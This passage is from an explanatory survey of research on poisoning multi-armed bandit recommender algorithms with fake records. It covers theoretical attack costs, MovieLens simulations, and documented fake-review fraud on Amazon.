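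Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They drew ten films at random, used each film's average rating as its probability of giving a reward of 1, and made the least popular film the target. Over a million rounds, with 20 repetitions, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. The attack waits until UCB has played each of the other nine films about 346 times, and those plays account for almost all of the remaining 0.32%. When they added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

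### Fake records in the starting data

Many systems load past data before launch, and somebody may have planted false records in it. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can add records only at that stage and has no access afterwards. They ask how many records it takes to make UCB choose the target arm in every round after launch.

If the target's mean is well above the minimum reward, the answer is again of order K log T, and the attack works mainly by making the other arms look bad. If the target's mean is close to the minimum, the attacker cannot push the other arms below it and must also raise the target's average, which every genuine play of the target pulls back down.

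For rewards between 0 and 1, suppose the attacker wants to hold the target's average at a small height h. Two quantities determine the cost:

- Genuine rewards near 0 dilute the fake ones over T rounds, so the attacker needs about hT fake records in which the target pays 1.
- UCB's confidence width for every other arm has to stay below h, which takes about 9σ² ln T / h² fake zeros per arm, where σ measures the noise in the rewards.

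Raising h by 1% adds 1% to the first number and takes about 2% off the second. The total is therefore smallest when the first number is twice the second, where it is of order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack can do substantially better, and that any attack close to this minimum must use about two thirds of its records to praise the target.

This is the opposite of the result for attackers who change rewards during the run, where lowering the rivals' rewards took far less corruption than raising the target's. The construction for Thompson sampling also puts two thirds of the records on the target, while the one for epsilon-greedy splits them equally.

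With two arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, an attacker needs about 59,000 fake records, 6% of the horizon, to promote an arm whose reward is always zero. Promoting B in the running example takes only about 110.

Zeng and colleagues also ran experiments on the version of MovieLens with 25 million ratings. They counted a rating of four stars or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. The target was *Glitter*, for which only 11 of 669 ratings counted as 1, and its competitors were the films with the most ratings. UCB began with five genuine records of each film plus the fake ones. It then chose *Glitter* in every round of every repetition, for all the horizons and numbers of films they tried.

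They compared this with an attacker who intervenes after launch and sets each competitor's reward to 0 whenever UCB plays it. Over a million rounds with ten films, UCB still chose films other than *Glitter* nearly half the time. Even with their averages forced to 0, the competitors trail *Glitter* by less than 0.02, which is too small a difference for UCB to detect reliably in a million rounds.

### What is known from real platforms

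The MovieLens experiments use real ratings only to set the arms' probabilities. The rewards in each run are simulated, and the learner treats every record as real. For ten films and a million rounds, the leading term in the 2026 paper's formula is about 124,000 fake records, including about 82,000 favourable ratings of *Glitter*. The film has only 669 genuine ratings, so a sudden gain of 82,000 good ones would be easy to spot. An attack on a target with a decent average is a more realistic threat because it needs only a few hundred or a few thousand records.

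Neither paper models a platform that filters its data, audits individual arms or checks who submitted a record. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge all three gaps in the 2025 paper. In the 2026 paper, they add that their estimates of what an attack requires assume very little genuine starting data. More genuine data would make averages harder to shift, but it would also reduce the exploration the attacker has to overcome, and they don't know which effect would be larger.

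Fake data that could be used in such attacks already exists. The 2026 paper cites research by Sherry He and colleagues, who observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in return for a five-star review and sometimes also paid a commission. They were promoting their own products, which fits the two-thirds result better than the older attacks that only lower rivals' rewards. Ma and Zhou also mention fake product reviews, and malware that generates fraudulent clicks, as reasons to study the problem.

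None of the papers in this section reports a live bandit system that was misled by false feedback in the way the theorems describe. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations and, separately, documented fraud. Connecting the two would require knowing which algorithm a platform runs, which records it discards and what it would have recommended without the fraud. Outsiders rarely have that information.
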